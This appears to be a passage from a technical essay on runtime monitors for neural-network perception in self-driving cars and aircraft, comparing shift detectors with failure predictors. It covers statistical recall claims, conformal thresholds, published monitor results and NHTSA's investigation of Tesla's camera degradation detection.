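The performance monitor's claim covers only an average, so perception may still have missed the one pedestrian in the window. The task-aware claim is closest to what people on the road need, but it is hard to derive. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Engineers can turn this goal into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by laser. But a car's emergency brake should stop for a pedestrian and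 may only need to slow the car a little for a moving vehicle. A simple laser reading can't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would be too cautious, so the car needs another neural network, which can make its own mistakes.

### The claims in untested conditions

The pedestrian detector from the case for shift detection failed on 0.1% of familiar frames, and 2% of its frames came from untested conditions. Suppose a shift detector flags 95% of the untested frames, and a failure predictor catches 80% of the errors on familiar frames. Nobody knows how perception performs on the untested frames, so the table gives both extremes. In the worst case, perception gets all of them wrong and the failure predictor catches none of the errors.

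| Monitor | Unflagged errors if perception gets every untested frame right | Unflagged errors if it gets every untested frame wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.098% of frames | 2.098% of frames |
| Shift detector | 0.098% | 0.198% |
| Failure predictor | 0.020% | 2.020% |
| Both | 0.020% | 0.120% |

The shift detector cuts the worst case to less than a tenth of its original value but does not change the best case, while the failure predictor cuts the best case to a fifth and hardly changes the worst. The shift detector is therefore far more useful to a developer who has to defend a worst-case figure, but a developer who believes that perception works in most new conditions gains more from the failure predictor.

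The last row also supports Wiederer and colleagues' advice to use both.

But the 95% is also an assumption. If the shift detector flags only half of the untested frames, the worst case for that detector alone rises to 1.1%.

### How many failures it takes to prove a recall

Suppose a monitor catches all $n$ failures in a test. If its true recall were 95%, the probability of that result would be $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n = 59$, so to support a claim of at least 95% recall with 95% confidence, a test needs 59 failures and the monitor has to catch every one. If the monitor misses one, the test needs 93 failures in total. At the same confidence, a claim of 99% recall needs 299 failures without a miss, and 99.9% needs 2,995.

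These numbers assume that failures are independent, but failures in neighbouring frames are not. If perception misses a pedestrian for three seconds at 10 frames per second, the recording contains 30 failed frames but only one event. A monitor that flags the first frame will probably flag the other 29, so 59 failed frames could come from two events. Large test sets also contain fewer independent failures than failed frames. TRIM's 918 failed frames came from about 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and failures within one scene often share a cause.

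If perception makes one dangerous miss in 50 hours of driving, collecting 59 separate misses takes about 2,950 hours, and somebody has to find them in the recordings. Halving the failure rate doubles the driving required. To claim 95% recall separately for rain and for darkness, a developer needs 59 failures in each condition. After an update, the perception network may no longer fail in the old cases, and the count starts again.

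The shift detector's claim about familiar conditions takes fewer labelled frames to support, because every frame counts as evidence, not only the failures. With no errors in 2,995 independent frames, a developer can claim an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. To measure the detector's recall of shifts in the same way, engineers would need a random sample of the shifts that the car will meet, including unforeseen ones.

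### What a conformal guarantee promises

Some monitors have a conformal guarantee, which engineers obtain by ranking a new score among the scores of past examples. Sinha and colleagues use this method to set the threshold for the taxiing aircraft in their fallback scheme.

Take a failure predictor and 19 failures that played no part in its training. Engineers set the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores, and the monitor raises an alarm at any score that is at least as high. If the next failure comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it takes the lowest place, so that the monitor misses it, is 1 in 20. In general, with the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores,

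$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

Setting the alarm threshold at the lowest score among 19 failures gives a recall of 95% only on average over all the sets of 19 failures that the engineers might have collected. If even the lowest score in their set happens to be rather high, the monitor will miss more than one failure in 20 for as long as the car uses that threshold. For 95% confidence in the threshold they actually have, 19 failures justify claiming a recall of at least 85%, and the engineers would need 59 to claim at least 95%.

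The guarantee also averages over conditions. If one failure in 20 happens at night, a monitor could miss every night-time failure, catch all the others and still have a recall of 95%.

The formula assumes that the 20 failures are exchangeable, meaning that any order of their scores is equally likely. Distribution shift violates this assumption. Suppose all 19 failures happened in dry weather and the car then drives into snow, where failures produce lower scores. If 40% of the snow failures score below the lowest dry-weather failure, the monitor misses them, and the calculation doesn't reveal this. Repeated frames also violate the assumption, since 19 frames of the same missed pedestrian contain little more information than one.

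When engineers set a shift detector's threshold from familiar frames, as with the lane monitor, the same formula limits only the false alarm rate in familiar driving. A shift doesn't invalidate that guarantee, and an alarm rate far above the limit is evidence that the new frames come from a different distribution. However, the guarantee doesn't limit the share of shifted frames that the detector misses.

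*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* describes a monitor that uses conformal prediction to calibrate the regions other road users might reach, then checks whether the car's planned path crosses them. For unfamiliar scenes, a separate filter makes these regions more or less conservative depending on how well the predictor has recently performed. The filter can therefore react only after the predictor has made some bad predictions.

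### Safety gained, hazard left and driving lost

A claim about unflagged errors leaves out what the alarms cost. In the evaluation framework that produced the simulated pedestrian test, Guerin and colleagues measure both. They give each situation a safety return $R^S$, a number for how safe the future is after a given perception output, and a mission return $R^M$, a number for how much progress the vehicle makes. They then compare the vehicle with the monitor, without it, and with perfect perception, and average over the test data:

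$$\text{Safety gain} = \overline{R^S_{\text{monitor}} - R^S_{\text{no monitor}}}$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \overline{R^S_{\text{perfect}} - R^S_{\text{monitor}}}$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \overline{R^M_{\text{no monitor}} - R^M_{\text{monitor}}}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the vehicle without a monitor. If perception is either right or wrong on each frame and all errors are equally bad, the safety gain is $er$ and the residual hazard is $e(1-r)$, the same quantity as in the failure predictor's claim. The availability cost is $(1-e)a$, where $a$ is the false-alarm rate.

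A developer can instead set the returns so that the hazard is an unfamiliar image that the monitor doesn't flag. Guerin and colleagues point out that this calculation leaves out the network's answers, so a developer who uses it treats perception as trustworthy on every familiar input and unusable on every unfamiliar one. The score can't support a safety case for a network that sometimes fails in familiar conditions, as every real network does.

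One experiment used ordinary and brightness-altered photographs to compare a monitor based on the classifier's own features with one based on features from an autoencoder. The autoencoder monitor was much better at finding the altered photographs. Calculations from the published gains and costs show that it flagged 57% of the classifier's errors and 45% of its correct answers. The classifier-based monitor flagged 23% of both, which is no better than chance.

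False alarms can also reduce safety, which the frame-by-frame version doesn't account for. Guerin and colleagues show this with a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. A network looks for landing spots away from roads and buildings, and the monitor rechecks each candidate at higher resolution. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on candidates alone, but about a third when scored on where the drone landed, because rejecting a good spot sometimes led to a worse landing.

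A car that brakes hard at every alarm can cause more crashes than its monitor prevents. Suppose perception makes ten dangerous misses in a million kilometres, and the monitor prevents eight of the resulting crashes. If false alarms also make the car brake hard 10,000 times over that distance, and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a rear-end collision, the braking causes ten crashes. Rear-end collisions usually do less harm than hitting a pedestrian, so the developer has to weigh severity as well as count crashes. A gentler response to alarms would improve the balance more than a small gain in recall.

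*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a driving monitor and includes the monitor in an assurance case for a car approaching a stopped car from behind.

### What the standards imply

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that road vehicles cause without any part breaking down. Schotschneider and colleagues quote its definition of a functional insufficiency, "an insufficiency inherent in the system that may lead to hazards". They count errors on familiar inputs, errors on unfamiliar inputs and vulnerability to deliberate attacks as functional insufficiencies. On that reading, the definition gives no reason to prefer either shift detection or failure prediction, but a developer who installs only a shift detector still has to deal with errors on familiar inputs in some other way.

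ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, is organised around the safety case. A safety case can in principle use any of the four claims, provided that the developer has evidence for the premises. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers should derive the requirements for a component such as a pedestrian detector from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, by working out how the component could contribute to a hazard. Engineers who follow this procedure for a monitor first identify the errors that can hurt someone, and then the conditions in which nobody has measured those errors.

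Shift detection has more explicit support in aviation. Dario and colleagues list EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, among several safety authorities that stress the need to monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues' runway detector is a good test of combining monitors because they published results for each monitor and for several combinations. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. The third, an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, compares values in the network's last layer with those from correct detections. All figures are shares of the 2,212 ordinary test images.

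| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct images rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images at random would also catch different errors, and their gains would nearly add up too.

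Two of the three monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. The detector failed on 20.2% of all images, compared with 22% of those the ODD monitor rejected and 21% of those the OOD monitor rejected. The OMS monitor was clearly better, since the detector failed on 38% of the images it rejected. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two catches errors in another 2.3% of all images but also rejects another 10.8% that have no errors. About 18% of these extra rejections are correct, which matches the error rate among the images the other two had accepted, so rejecting the same number of those images at random would have worked as well.

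The accepted images also remain unreliable. All three monitors together reject 41% of the images, and the error rate among the accepted images is 17.7%, not much below the original 20.2%. The residual hazard is lower, at 10.5%, mainly because it is a share of all images, including the rejected ones.

An advocate of ODD monitoring could fairly object to this scoring, because an aircraft outside the permitted approach should not rely on the detector at all.

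### When the premises fail

Dario and colleagues then altered the same test images with blur, fog, noise and brightness changes, each at three levels. The table gives results for some of these alterations, converted into monitor recall and false-alarm rates.

| Images | Detector's error rate | OOD monitor: recall / false alarms | OMS monitor: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
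| Thickest fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strongest brightness change | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Heaviest noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The shift detector's claim fails under frosted blur. The perception model's error rate nearly doubled on the blurred images, but the shift detector flagged 19% of them, the same share as of ordinary images. A developer who took the unchanged alarm rate as a sign that the measured error rate still applied would have underestimated the true error rate by nearly half. The four image properties evidently don't capture this kind of blur, although a richer shift detector might.

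The failure predictor's claim does not hold under heavy noise. The OMS monitor's recall fell from 20% to 6% while the detector's error rate quadrupled. With the figures from ordinary images, $e(1-r)$ gives unflagged errors on 16% of images, but the true share under heavy noise was 77%. In some other conditions, such as the brightness change, the monitor's recall rose. This is a problem for a safety claim because nobody could have said beforehand whether recall would rise or fall. The OMS monitor learned only from correct detections, so a monitor trained on failures might hold up better.

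On the noisy images, the two monitors work well together, because the OOD monitor rejects every image that the OMS monitor would have accepted. In thick fog, the OOD monitor's rejections are mostly unnecessary, since the detector still gets 71% of the images right. Dario and colleagues accept these unnecessary rejections because such conditions are rare. They recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then using the OMS monitor for finer distinctions. The same policy would be harder to accept for a car driven where fog is common.

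### Counting every rare scene as unsafe

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a shift detector with a failure predictor for a self-driving car's planner. The planner takes road users and a map as given, so the system doesn't look for perception errors. The shift detector estimates how probable the scene is under the training data, and the failure predictor predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision or leave the road.

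The test used simulated driving based on nuPlan, which sorts its recordings into 73 scenario types. Wang and colleagues treated the more common half of the types, which contain 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. They counted a situation as unsafe if the scene was unfamiliar or the car committed a violation. With this definition, the combined system averaged 90.5% recall over four planners, while two simpler methods reached 55% and 66%.

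Nearly all of that recall came from unfamiliar scenes. Only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points came from familiar scenes with a violation, which a shift detector would miss. Another 10.7 points came from unfamiliar scenes in which the car drove without any violation. These would be false alarms for a monitor meant to flag errors. Because Wang and colleagues count every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, their result can't show that unfamiliar scenes warrant an alarm.

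They also report no false-alarm rate for the combination, and the results for the separate parts suggest it is high. With its threshold set to catch 95% of collisions, the collision predictor also flagged 58% of the cases without one. The shift detector, set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, also accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones, so it caught only 39% of them. Raising that to 90% would probably take a threshold that rejects many more familiar scenes, unless the collision predictor caught most of the rest.

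The worst-case table shows that the idea behind the system is sound. In one example that illustrates it, a planner turned left in dense traffic and hit another vehicle. The planner's training data included this type of scenario, so a shift detector would have had no shift to detect.

### Tesla's detection of degraded cameras

Millions of cars on public roads already carry a monitor of this general kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, and the driver has to take over when it can't handle a situation. Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The system is meant to detect when conditions such as glare or dust impair the cameras, and warn the driver.

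NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection in June 2024. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

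In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers an estimated 2.4 million cars, to an engineering analysis. This could lead to a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged". In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asked which conditions the system can't recognise and how the system identifies an obstruction, for example from confidence scores or sensor status. It also asked how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver.

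The nine crashes can't show how often the system works, because NHTSA looked for crashes, not for drives on which a timely warning prevented one. The agency also suspects that limits in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting. The documents give no recall or false-alarm rate, and they don't establish whether the system measures novelty, predicts errors or does something else.

NHTSA wants such a monitor to detect reduced visibility, which its letter defines by its effect, as conditions that the vehicle can't clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The agency stresses that glare, fog and airborne dust are relatively common. Training data for a large fleet may well include many examples of them, in which case a shift detector could score an image obscured by glare as familiar.

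NHTSA asked about timing, which none of the four claims covers. Its letter suggests that the drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they had to intervene. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in a second. If a monitor raises its alarm one second before impact, any frame-by-frame count will record the failure as detected, but the driver will have hardly begun to react. A recall claim for a car that relies on its driver to intervene therefore needs a deadline, such as detecting 95% of failures at least three seconds before a collision. The monitor must also detect all 59 failures used to prove the claim by that deadline.
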